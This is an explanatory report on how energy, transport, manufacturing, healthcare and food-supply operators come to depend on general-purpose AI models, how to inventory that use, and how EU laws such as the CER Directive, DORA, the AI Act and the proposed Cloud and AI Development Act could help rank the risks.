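# General-purpose AI models in energy, transport, manufacturing, healthcare and food supply: the risks of dependence and how to assess them

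## What general-purpose models are and why essential services are a special case

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, can do many kinds of task and can be built into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known examples.

Developers train a general-purpose model by passing very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The trained model can summarise a maintenance log and write code for a factory controller, though no engineer wrote instructions for either task.

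Grid companies, railways, factories, hospitals and food distributors have started to use these models. Each is an operator, an organisation that runs an essential service. Some of their tasks, such as balancing a grid or dispensing medicines, are essential functions, meaning that a failure would endanger people or interrupt supply. An operator that relies on a general-purpose model for such a task takes on some unusual risks. The model may be wrong in work for which nobody certified it, and it may be wrong in many organisations at once. The company that makes it may also change it without asking the operator, or withdraw it suddenly.

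### Model, product and service

A hospital can't use a model on its own. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an "AI system" only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Three parties are usually involved in providing the finished service, and each controls something different.

The model provider trains the model, makes it available, and decides what it learns from, when a new version replaces the old one, and who may have access. The supplier sells a product or service that runs on someone else's model. It picks the model, connects the data and decides which settings the customer sees. The operator decides which tasks to hand over and who checks the results. EU law divides the duties along similar lines. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the duties for models apply whatever the final use, while the duties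 for systems depend on the context. It is therefore mostly up to the supplier and the operator to judge whether a given model belongs in a control room.

In food distribution, for example, restaurants send in their orders by email, voicemail and photographs of handwritten notes, and someone has to enter these into the distributor's ordering system. The software company Choco sells a product that does this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the model provider, Choco is the supplier and the distributors are the operators. OpenAI's *Choco automates food distribution with AI agents* (2026) puts the volume at more than 8.8 million orders a year.

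The chain is often longer. The Singapore rail operator SMRT is piloting Jarvis, a maintenance platform with a chatbot that uses more than 30 years of operating and failure data to answer engineers' questions. Computer Weekly reports that large language models power the chatbot. SMRT's technology arm, Strides, developed Jarvis with Oracle, whose cloud service connects SMRT to the language models, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. An engineer who asks Jarvis about a faulty platform door therefore relies on Strides, Oracle and whichever company trained the model.

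The model can also be a replaceable part. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a presentation to customers, includes a diagram of a Siemens programming assistant. In the diagram, software called an orchestrator sits between the engineer and two language models, identified only by the placeholders XY and YZ. With this design, a supplier could replace the model without changing how the product looks.

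### Three routes into an operator

In all the examples so far, the model arrived inside a supplier's product, which is where an operator most easily loses sight of it. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, is piloting an assistant called Genie from the energy software company OATI. In *Under the Hood of CAISO's AI Outage Management Pilot*, OATI calls Genie "purpose-built for energy" and says it hosts the tool in its own data centres. That description fits the product but not the underlying models. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing on the grid operator's behalf in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, say the pilot draws on large language models "such as the one powering ChatGPT".

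An operator can also deal directly with the model provider. The operator's developers either send requests to the provider's computers through a programming interface or download a model and run it in-house. In both cases, the operator takes over the supplier's job, including choosing and testing the model. The provider has less control over a downloaded model, because it cannot recall a model once it has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

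The remaining route needs no project, because a member of staff can paste a fault report into a public chatbot. Such use is called shadow AI when the organisation has neither approved nor recorded it. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists troubleshooting, code generation and incident analysis among the likely uses of shadow AI. The operator has no contract covering such use, and its operational data may end up on someone else's servers.

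### Four degrees of authority

How a model arrives matters less for safety than what it may do once it is there. Four degrees are worth telling apart.

**It informs.** The model finds or explains something, and a person decides. Genie works this way. A grid operator must check a stream of requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance, and the relevant procedures run to hundreds of documents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how Genie would point staff to the few documents and paragraphs relevant to each request. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say its suggestions are advisory. Jarvis is also advisory in Singapore, where the engineers remain accountable, according to STRIDES's *Case Study*.

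**The model drafts work** that a person then corrects and uses. Siemens (2024) announced that engineers at the German industrial group thyssenkrupp would use its Industrial Copilot from 2025 to help write code for programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that run factory machines. If an engineer misses a mistake in the draft, the faulty code ends up controlling a machine.

**It acts after approval.** The model prepares an action, which a person must approve before it takes effect. In the ordinary mode of Choco's product, staff see each order beside the original message and approve it before it enters the distributor's system.

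Choco also offers an Autopilot mode, which processes orders without human review if they meet a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Choco's *OrderAgent* (2025) reports that many distributors now automate more than half of their orders.

As Choco's two modes show, the degree of authority can be a setting that an operator may change long after the purchase. A more consequential case comes from healthcare in Utah, where an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the state waived its usual rules for the pilot. Human doctors check the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The company will then check a 10% sample, and after that it will check cases at random,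 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The chatbot does the same work throughout, but it moves from acting after approval to acting alone. The prospect of it acting alone is a large part of the controversy. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt because automatic renewal could miss side effects and drug interactions.

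Human approval can also become less careful without anyone changing a setting. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should reject it, and speed encourages it. Choco says typing in a 40-line order takes seven or eight minutes, while reviewing one that its software has prepared takes less than 30 seconds. If that holds for a 40-line order, the clerk spends less than a second on each line. Some people will check properly at that pace, but many will approve the order without doing so.

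An operator can respond with bounded deployment, which means using the model but limiting what it may do, what it connects to and how much harm an error can cause. Thapa and colleagues include narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo an action among the measures. Genie's advisory role is a simple example of bounded deployment.

### What marks essential services out

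When a chatbot gives an advertising agency a wrong answer, the result is an awkward email. The same error rate can be intolerable in an essential service, for reasons that have more to do with the service than with the model.

These services run continuously. Engineers can't shut down a grid to try a new tool, so the windows for testing are short. Much of the equipment is also old. The computers and controllers that run physical equipment, called operational technology as distinct from office IT, were often designed before anyone considered connecting them to an AI model. Thapa and colleagues point out that the designers secured these systems on the assumption that networks would be separate, procedures would be stable and decisions would be made at human pace. A language model that reads from many systems and proposes actions in seconds makes each of those assumptions less reliable.

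Errors can also injure people, and there may be little time to catch them. The US energy laboratory NLR is developing a language-model assistant for control rooms. Its *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) cites a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that rate, operators could use help, but there is good reason to doubt that they would check the assistant's output closely.

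EU governments may restrict trade or investment on grounds of public order to protect a fundamental interest of society, such as the supply of essential services. These services also depend on one another; for example, hospitals need electricity, and food distributors need roads and fuel. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker tampers with a document that an AI assistant for the power grid consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and the stress spreads to neighbouring systems while other tools reuse the same bad information. Each step is believable, but the chain as a whole is hypothetical. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on how failures spread between systems is sparse, and only 23 of the 226 sources in their review address it.

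Essential services have to keep running, so an operator needs a fallback, a way to perform an essential function when the model is unavailable or nobody trusts it. The principle is much older than AI. Singapore had a run of train disruptions between July and September 2025, caused by faults in signalling, power and the trains themselves. Although the causes were unrelated, a taskforce whose findings the Land Transport Authority published called for more backup systems and procedures, so that trains could keep running or resume sooner after a minor fault.

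The quality of a fallback depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully the operator can replace the model with another model, other software or people. A model that works well tends to become harder to replace. One distributor quoted by Choco had four people who could not cope with 240 customers a week. With the software, two people handle more than 1,000, and the other two have moved to sales. If the software suddenly stopped, the distributor would have half as many people doing this work and more than four times as many customers as when it was already struggling.

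### Five distinguishing features, and how new they are

Five features set general-purpose models apart from certified software, which an independent body has checked against a written specification, and from AI that does a single task:

- they have no fixed purpose;
- many organisations use the same model;
- the model changes frequently;
- an outside company controls it;
- anyone can use it, including attackers.

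Of these five features, only the lack of a fixed purpose is more than a difference in degree from earlier technology. Hospitals and railways already share a few operating systems and cloud hosts, they already receive updates they did not ask for, and criminals can buy the same products they do. Infrastructure companies also have long experience with AI. Participants in a 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that these companies had used it for prediction and for spotting anomalies for many years.

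The chatbot in Network Rail's *Digital Assistant* answers the British rail company's customers. Its builders defined a set of requests, such as "I want to buy a train ticket", which gets a fixed answer, so a tester can check the whole set. Single-task AI is harder to check, but when one of Jarvis's predictive models forecasts that a part is wearing out, engineers can compare the forecast with what happens to the part. The language model in the same platform will attempt any question an engineer types, and no list of correct answers exists. A spreadsheet also has no fixed purpose, but it computes a formula that somebody entered and a colleague can read. A general-purpose model has no such formula, and a good score on one set of questions is weak evidence of how it will do on the next. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the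 level that many high-stakes settings require.

Common-cause failure is an old engineering problem in which several safeguards or organisations fail together because something they share has failed. Thapa and colleagues argue that shared models create this kind of risk and that concentration makes it worse. According to the European Commission, only a handful of companies are behind the most advanced models. General-purpose models also extend the problem to a wider range of systems. A pharmacy system and a railway maintenance tool would once have had little code in common, but both may now use the same model.

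Providers of ordinary online software also change their products often, retire them and cut off customers, much as users of two of Anthropic's Claude models lost access in the suspension of June 2026. However, the maker of conventional software can tell operators what it altered in an update. A model provider can describe what it intended to change, but it cannot list every question that the new version will answer differently. Because models lack a specification, frequent changes to them are harder to manage than changes to ordinary software.

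Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, and that an AI agent in a competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Thapa and colleagues add that anyone attacking a power station or factory still needs access to the target and knowledge of its particular process. The models make attacks much easier, but they don't remove those barriers.

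Thapa and colleagues would also count systems that act faster than people can supervise them as new in kind. Speed alone doesn't seem enough, because protective relays have disconnected faulty power lines in a fraction of a second for decades, without anyone approving each disconnection. Operators accept this because a relay can take very few actions and follows a rule that an engineer wrote and tested. A general-purpose model acting alone at that speed would choose from a far wider range of actions, without any such rule.

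## Finding out where the models are in use

An operator can't test, limit or replace a model that it doesn't know it has, so an assessment starts with an inventory of the essential functions that depend on a general-purpose model. For each function, the inventory names the product, the model and the person responsible. According to Digital Health Insights, even good security testing in hospitals doesn't protect an AI tool that is missing from the inventory.

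Such a list is harder to compile than a list of ordinary software, because often nobody in the organisation decided to adopt the model. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an American industry group, considers finding out where AI is in use one of the weakest points in managing it, because AI increasingly arrives inside products that organisations bought for other reasons.

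### Building the list

To find out where AI models are in use, an operator can start with its essential functions and write down, for each one, who performs it, what information they rely on and which software produces that information. This works better than going through the software register that most operators already keep and marking the products that contain AI. The register covers only the software that the IT department knows about, and it doesn't show which products matter.

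If a hospital pharmacist checks a prescription against a language model's summary of the patient's record, dispensing depends on that model, even if the pharmacy's own software contains no AI. It is reasonable to stop tracing such dependencies at the point where a wrong or missing input would no longer change what anyone does.

The next step is to write to the suppliers. "Does your product use AI?" is a poor question, because the answer will often be yes and the operator will have learned almost nothing. More useful questions are:

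- Which features call a model, and which company trained it?
- Which version does the product use, and does that version stay fixed?
- Whose computers does the model run on?
- Which other models can the product switch to, and who decides?
- How much notice do customers get before a change?

The question about versions needs care because providers commonly offer both a dated version, which stays the same until they retire it, and a general name that points to whichever version is current. A supplier that uses the general name can truthfully give the same answer for two years while the underlying model changes several times. An answer can also be accurate but useless, as with the placeholder names in the Siemens diagram.

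Some suppliers will refuse to answer, and some won't know. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, buys from tens of thousands of suppliers. In the Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), one of the company's security executives recommends contract clauses on AI and disclosure by suppliers, and says the company's own customers now ask it similar questions. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre for sharing security information, gave hospitals much the same advice in July 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*. If a supplier can't or won't answer, the operator should record "unknown" rather than "none" and plan as if the product contained a model that can change.

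Records can be used to check what people report. Network logs show which computers contact the addresses of model providers, and invoices, expense claims and cloud bills show who pays for the models. Both are incomplete. If a supplier's server passes requests on to a model, the operator's log contains only the supplier's address. For instance, a log of the California grid operator's traffic to OATI would not show which language model answered a question put to Genie. Free chatbots and features that a supplier adds under an existing contract produce no invoice. Operators also buy models through cloud companies, as OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes, and the bill may then name only the cloud service.

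Logs from the office network can miss AI use in the control room. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says too many organisations rely on IT monitoring that doesn't cover operational technology. His company, Dragos, sells monitoring for operational technology and so has an interest in the claim, but the gap he describes could leave an inventory of AI use incomplete.

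Some uses can be found only by asking staff. An engineer who photographs a fault code with a personal phone and asks a chatbot about it leaves no trace in the operator's records. People are unlikely to admit this if they expect punishment, so the survey should be anonymous. It should also ask about tasks ("How did you write your last incident summary?") before it asks about tools, because some people won't think of a button in their word processor as AI. HEAL Security's *Health System Security Leaders Say Visibility Is the Price of Permitting AI* summarises a discussion in which hospital security leaders favoured coaching staff towards approved tools over just refusing. Another participant worked for Netskope, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, but the advice is still sensible because people may keep using AI under a ban and stop reporting it.

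Each entry in the finished inventory should give the function, the product, the supplier, the model and version, and where the model runs. It should also state whether the model informs, drafts, acts after approval or acts alone, who owns the entry, and when someone last checked it.

### AI bills of materials

Software companies sometimes give customers a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, so that customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials lists a product's models and data as well as its software components. An executive at GE Vernova wants such lists for industrial products, so that the manufacturer, its customers and eventually regulators can see what the products contain.

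The main attraction for an operator is that a computer could search the answers. When a model provider announces that it will retire a version, an operator with bills of materials for 300 products could find the affected ones in minutes. This is still mostly a prospect. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, have fields for models and datasets, but suppliers may leave them blank. EU law requires model providers to document their models, which should help suppliers fill in some of these fields. Clinton nevertheless writes that AI components have no provenance standard, and that organisations cannot establish where their models came from, how they were tested or who has since modified them.

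Even a complete bill would leave out a lot. It describes the product on the day the supplier wrote it, but a hosted model can change the next day. It can list the models a product may call, but not which one answered a particular question. The entry for training data will often lack detail too because, as OpenMined notes, a company can release a model's weights without fully disclosing how it modified the data or trained the model.

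The more serious omission is that the bill of materials doesn't show how the operator uses the product. Choco's software would have the same bill of materials at a distributor that approves every order and at one that has switched on Autopilot. In the alliance's study, according to Clinton, security chiefs attributed most of the risk to permissions, data connections and monitoring, and less to the model itself. Operators have to record those things themselves. Shadow AI doesn't come with a bill of materials.

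### How common AI is in each sector

Official surveys give an operator a rough idea of what it should find. In Finland, for example, 83% of firms with at least 100 staff used AI in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). A large Finnish operator whose inventory lists no AI use therefore has reason to suspect that the inventory is incomplete.

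Two surveys provide most of the figures by sector. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs an annual survey of firms with at least ten staff. In 2025, 20% of these firms used AI (Eurostat, *Digitalisation in Europe*, 2026). The survey excludes healthcare and farming (survey notes, reprinted by EU Reporter). The US Census Bureau's survey includes healthcare. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

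The energy and transport figures below come from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses Eurostat's data. The manufacturing figure is less certain. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) dates it to 2024, but IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* (2025) reports that every sector outside IT and professional services was below 16% in 2024, so the figure is probably from 2025. The American figures come from Census data, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts for healthcare and Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports for wholesalers.

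| Sector | Closest official category | Firms using AI | Question to firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity and utilities | 34% (EU, 2025) | Any AI technology in use? |
| Transport | Transport and storage | Generally below 12% (EU, 2025) | Any AI technology in use? |
| Manufacturing | Manufacturing | 17.3% (EU, probably 2025) | Any AI technology in use? |
| Healthcare | Health care and social assistance | 27.6% (US, September–October 2026) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks? |
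| Food supply | Wholesalers of all kinds | Below the 17–20% for all firms (US, December 2025–May 2026) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks? |

Food supply has no category of its own because it spans farms, factories, wholesalers, lorries and shops. The "food" in Eurostat's "accommodation and food" means restaurants, where AI use is also generally below 12%. The American data rank the other sectors similarly. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places transport and agriculture among the sectors that use AI least nationally, and manufacturing in the lower half.

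The 2025 European figures are already out of date. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rate rose by 17 percentage points to 55%. Among American healthcare businesses, the rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in less than a year. Operators should therefore treat the 2025 figures as minimums.

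None of the figures in the table separates general-purpose models from other AI. Eurostat comes closest because it asks about types of AI. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 11.8% of firms used AI to analyse written language in 2025, but older single-purpose programs can do that too. About 9% used AI to generate text, speech or code, which is a better proxy for the use of general-purpose models. A separate American survey of workers covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its use grew fastest in manufacturing among the five industries plotted in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

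The surveys also provide little information about whether firms use AI for essential functions. They count a grid company that uses AI to illustrate its newsletter the same as one that uses it to plan outages. IO+ reports that 34% of the European firms using AI in 2024 used it for marketing and sales.

Small changes to a survey question can greatly change the results. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and about 10% said yes. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the figure rose to about 18% when the bureau asked about any business function instead. An operator that asks its departments only about AI in "operations" could miss just as much use.

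Estimates of AI use also depend on which firms are sampled. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the payment records cover only businesses in the sample of the payments company Ramp (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Firm size explains part of the difference between estimates. Willison's chart of the Census data shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI in October 2026, which is probably a better guide for a grid company or a large hospital than the average for all firms.

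The European data offer some indirect evidence of shadow AI. According to data.europa.eu, about a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, while 9% of firms report using AI to generate text, speech or code. Some of the gap is probably use that employers don't know about, but the figures also differ because one counts people and the other counts firms, and large firms, which use AI more, employ many of the people. Direct evidence from essential services consists mostly of warnings, such as the hospital security leaders' concern about shadow tools and supplier upgrades. These warnings suggest that those responsible for security think shadow AI is widespread, but they don't establish how widespread it is.

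### What security chiefs report

The Internet Security Alliance's 2026 study asked security chiefs in defence, finance, healthcare, energy and IT what was going wrong as their organisations adopted AI. According to Clinton, each of them defends an enterprise that already runs AI at production scale. All five sector reviews covered the same four questions: what policy gaps AI had opened, what policies would close them, what each sector needed in particular, and how industry and government could best assure good governance. The alliance then fed the reviews into AI tools, which picked out eight points common to all of them.

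The most relevant finding for an inventory is that AI adoption was outpacing governance in every sector. In one sector, even a mature, well-funded programme with review boards and a single platform for deploying AI reportedly could not keep up with adoption in its own organisation, so a rural hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to manage it.

The study is weaker evidence than its unanimity suggests. Only energy and healthcare overlap directly with the sectors in the table, and the energy review draws on a presentation by one equipment maker, not a grid company. The study gives no adoption percentages and does not separate general-purpose models from other AI. Its method also made some agreement likely, because the respondents hold the same kind of job and answered the same questions, and an AI tool looked for common ground.

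In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Federal agencies had to prepare AI risk assessments for each infrastructure sector by January 2024. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined these assessments and found that none fully covered the six activities it considered the basis of a sound assessment.

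### What model providers can see

Model providers may have a better view of where their models are in use, because every request to a hosted model passes through computers that they own or rent. They publish usage statistics and customer stories. OpenAI's story about Choco is informative because it names the supplier, the task and the volume of orders. But providers choose which stories to tell, so these collected successes are not a complete record of where the models are in use.

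The statistics cover much more use, but in less detail. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, matches conversations with the company's Claude models to a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. The index shows what kinds of work the models are used for, but it is harder to tell whether that work supports an essential function. A request to summarise a maintenance log looks much the same whether the log is for a hospital's ventilators or a cinema's air conditioning.

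Providers' records can also miss or misclassify uses further down the supply chain. When a food distributor processes an order through Choco, OpenAI receives the request from Choco, a software company, so the request could be counted under software if usage is sorted by customers' industry. If an operator downloads a model and runs it itself, the provider normally receives none of the requests. Even perfect records of requests would not show what happens at the operator when an answer is wrong or missing.

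### How an inventory goes wrong

An inventory can become out of date without anyone editing it, most obviously when a supplier replaces the model without telling customers. The product's name, screen and price stay the same, but its answers may become longer or shorter or arrive faster, or it may refuse requests it used to accept. An operator can detect this by asking the product a few dozen standard questions every week and comparing the answers with saved ones. Models often word the same answer differently each time, so the operator first has to ask each question several times to learn the normal variation. Checking the supplier's list of subcontractors also helps, because a new model provider may appear there before any announcement.

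If one product calls several models, the inventory may name only the one in the supplier's advertising. One sign of this is uneven behaviour. For example, during an outage at one model provider, the product's chat function might stop while its document search keeps working. Some suppliers save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so an operator that tests only with easy questions will not have tested the model that handles the hard ones. The simplest remedy is to require the supplier to log which model produced each answer.

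Comparing sources can reveal hidden use by staff. For example, nobody in the survey admits to using a chatbot, but the network log shows steady traffic to one. In another case, the traffic stops after a ban, but incident reports keep arriving just as quickly and in the same fluent style. Neither observation proves much about any individual, so both are good reasons to ask staff again with better assurances, but poor grounds for discipline.

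A pilot becomes routine use gradually. OpenMined describes operators that adopted office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and went on to use AI for alerts and for interpreting data from power grids, transit and healthcare. It doesn't say how many did so, but the path is plausible because each step is small. The inventory still lists the tool as a trial after the end date has passed and the number of users has grown. New staff learn the task only with the tool, so the ability to work without it is already disappearing, and the shift struggles when the tool is down.

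The opposite error is closing an entry too early. Clinton notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks using their own credentials, commonly keep those credentials and their data connections after their purpose ends. The inventory then lists the project as finished while the access log shows its account still signing in. A yearly review would find this late, and the security chiefs in all five sectors said that annual assessments cannot keep up with systems that change between reviews. An operator should therefore recheck an entry whenever a contract comes up for renewal, a supplier adds a feature, or someone changes what the model may do.

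## Ranking uses by the harm a failure would cause

A finished inventory may list hundreds of uses, and no operator can test them all thoroughly or prepare a fallback for each. The sensible order for examining them is by the harm a failure would cause, which has little to do with the product's price or how well known its model is.

A model can fail by stopping, which people soon notice, or by giving wrong answers while it keeps running, which may go unnoticed for weeks. For some uses, one kind of failure is harmless and the other is dangerous, so an operator should consider both and rank the use by the worse one.

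Several EU laws contain tests for deciding which organisations, technology companies or models matter most. Parts of these tests can be adapted to rank the uses of AI inside a hospital or grid company, though none was written for that purpose.

### The test for essential services

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive required each member state to identify, by 17 July 2026, the organisations whose disruption would most damage essential services in sectors including energy, transport, health and food. Article 7 lists six criteria for judging whether a disruption would be significant, and each can be turned into a question about a model.

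| Criterion in Article 7 | Equivalent question about one use of a model |
|---|---|
| Number of users relying on the service | How many people does the task serve? |
| Dependence of other sectors | Which other services would notice if the task went wrong? |
| Degree and duration of the impact on the economy, environment, safety or health | How bad would the harm be, and how long would it last? |
| Market share | How much of the task passes through the model? |
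| Geographic area, especially isolated regions | Does the task serve places that nobody else can reach quickly? |
| Importance in maintaining the service, given the alternatives | Who or what else could do the task? |

A recital reprinted with the European Union's *Article 7 Significant disruptive effect* (2022) adds that governments should consider effects on supply chains where they can. For a food wholesaler that plans deliveries with a model, this would include effects on the hospital kitchens it supplies.

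The directive sets no numerical thresholds. Governments may choose their own, and the European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on applying the criteria. Operators have nine months after a government notifies them that they are on the list to assess everything that could disrupt their service. Governments had a month to send the notices, so the last operators identified by the July deadline should finish around May 2027. The assessment should cover the loss of a model if that loss would stop an essential service.

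The criteria measure disruption, so they work better for judging the loss of a model than for judging its wrong answers. If a model puts the wrong dose in a patient's record, the patient may die without any disruption to the hospital.

### The test for shared technology companies

EU financial supervisors have a more exact test for which technology companies are critical. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets them designate a company as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly. The act's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022) gives four criteria: how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the firms that rely on the company are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

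The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the thresholds. To pass the first stage, a company must support critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in some category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. Its customers must include institutions that matter to the whole financial system, such as one bank of global importance. At least 10% of the firms in a category must also have no alternative with enough capacity or find it highly difficult to move to another provider. Supervisors then make a more qualitative judgement about the companies that pass.

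To apply these tests outside finance, suppose a country has 200 hospitals, and 24 of them check prescriptions with products that run on the same model. Those 24 are 12% of hospitals, which is above the threshold, and they have more than 10% of the country's beds and include its main trauma centre. But if only 15 of them would struggle to replace the model, the share is 7.5% and the model fails the last test. A supervisor would reasonably turn to something else, although those 15 hospitals would still struggle to replace the model. The percentages are useful to someone responsible for a whole sector. An individual operator should ask whether it could replace the model, and ignore the threshold.

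DORA also counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so two banks with different suppliers would both count as relying on a model provider if both suppliers use it. Supervisors can trace these links because financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. Other sectors could make the same count with an inventory that names the model behind each product.

### The test for models

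Of the three tests, only the one in the EU AI Act concerns models directly. The Act imposes extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that the most capable models could cause serious harm on a large scale. A model is presumed to be capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which cover:

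- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market because of its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This count can understate how many organisations depend on a model. A supplier such as Choco can be one registered user while serving many food distributors, and a model that operators download and run themselves may have few registered users or none.

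Annex XIII gives one result per model, which is the larger difficulty for ranking uses. If a hospital uses the same model to write its newsletter and to summarise drug allergies, both uses get the same result. The designation is still worth recording in the inventory, since it suggests that the same fault would affect many other organisations. But an undesignated small model can be just as dangerous if it controls a pump.

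### Public order in the Cloud and AI Development Act

Governments have another reason to care which technology an operator uses, because a foreign company or government might be able to interfere with it. This is the main concern behind the sovereignty rules in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which was proposed on 3 June 2026 and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

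The proposal relies heavily on the idea of public order but does not define it. Its recitals describe three ways that dependence on foreign-controlled cloud companies can threaten public order: misuse, such as sabotage or remote control; access to information, including espionage; and pressure on a customer that cannot easily leave, for example through an embargo or monopoly prices. They do not include accidental model errors, so the proposal covers only some of the risks an operator faces.

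Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after, each member state would have to identify the public-sector activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order. The assessment would cover essential services such as energy, transport, health and food, as well as manufacturing, defence, policing, justice and border management. For each activity, the government would consider how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state or company gained unlawful access to it, and what would happen if the service stopped. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 of the four "Union assurance levels". Public bodies doing other work would need level 1.

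Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Global Tech, describe the main requirements:

- At level 1, the cloud company keeps its infrastructure and its customers' data in the EU. The company assesses itself.
- Level 2 adds an independent audit and requires the staff to be in the EU. A foreign-controlled company must show that it has measures to prevent foreign access to data and to keep the service running.
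- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the foreign country as offering enough safeguards.
- Level 4 has no such exception, and no foreign entity may control the design or development of the software components.

**These levels apply to cloud services, not to the models that run on them.** A public hospital could run an American model on a level 3 European cloud, but the certificate would cover only the cloud. If the hospital had downloaded the model, this arrangement would offer some protection because the American company could not switch the model off, but it would not prevent wrong answers. Level 4 requires software components to be free of foreign control, and it isn't clear whether an auditor would count a model as one of them.

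Private operators in the sectors that EU cybersecurity law lists as highly critical, including energy, transport and health, can choose whether to carry out similar assessments, though the Commission could later make them compulsory. The list leaves out food companies and most factories.

### The case for the proposal, and the objections

The Commission begins its case with the concentration of the European cloud market, where three companies from outside the EU hold over 70%. European companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Foreign laws can oblige the three companies to hand over data or interrupt a service. The Commission argues that the European versions sold by large cloud companies do not solve this, because the parent company remains subject to foreign law. It also expects most public services won't need the highest levels.

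The suspension of two Claude models in the same month showed that sudden withdrawal is a real risk, but the assurance levels would not necessarily have protected the models' users.

Cost is the most practical objection. The Commission accepts that public bodies, cloud companies and some private operators will have to pay to comply, but argues that cheaper IT and faster procurement will compensate public bodies. A public buyer could ignore the required level if meeting it would cost disproportionately more. However, *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Eubelius, points out that the proposal doesn't define "disproportionate", whereas another recent EU proposal presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. Eubelius expects competitors to bring legal challenges when buyers use the exception. A hospital with a small legal department may therefore decide not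 to use it.

The proposal would also exclude some good suppliers. The Commission could recognise a foreign country at level 3 only if that country cannot force its cloud companies to disrupt a service or apply its sanctions, unless European law also accepts those sanctions. Any country that applies its sanctions to its companies' foreign business would struggle to meet this condition. Operators could then lose access to the most capable services for the activities where a government considers failure most serious. European ownership removes one cause of failure, but a European company can still have an outage or go bankrupt. Relying on the few companies that reach level 4 for critical services could also create a new concentration. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring governments to consider using several cloud companies.

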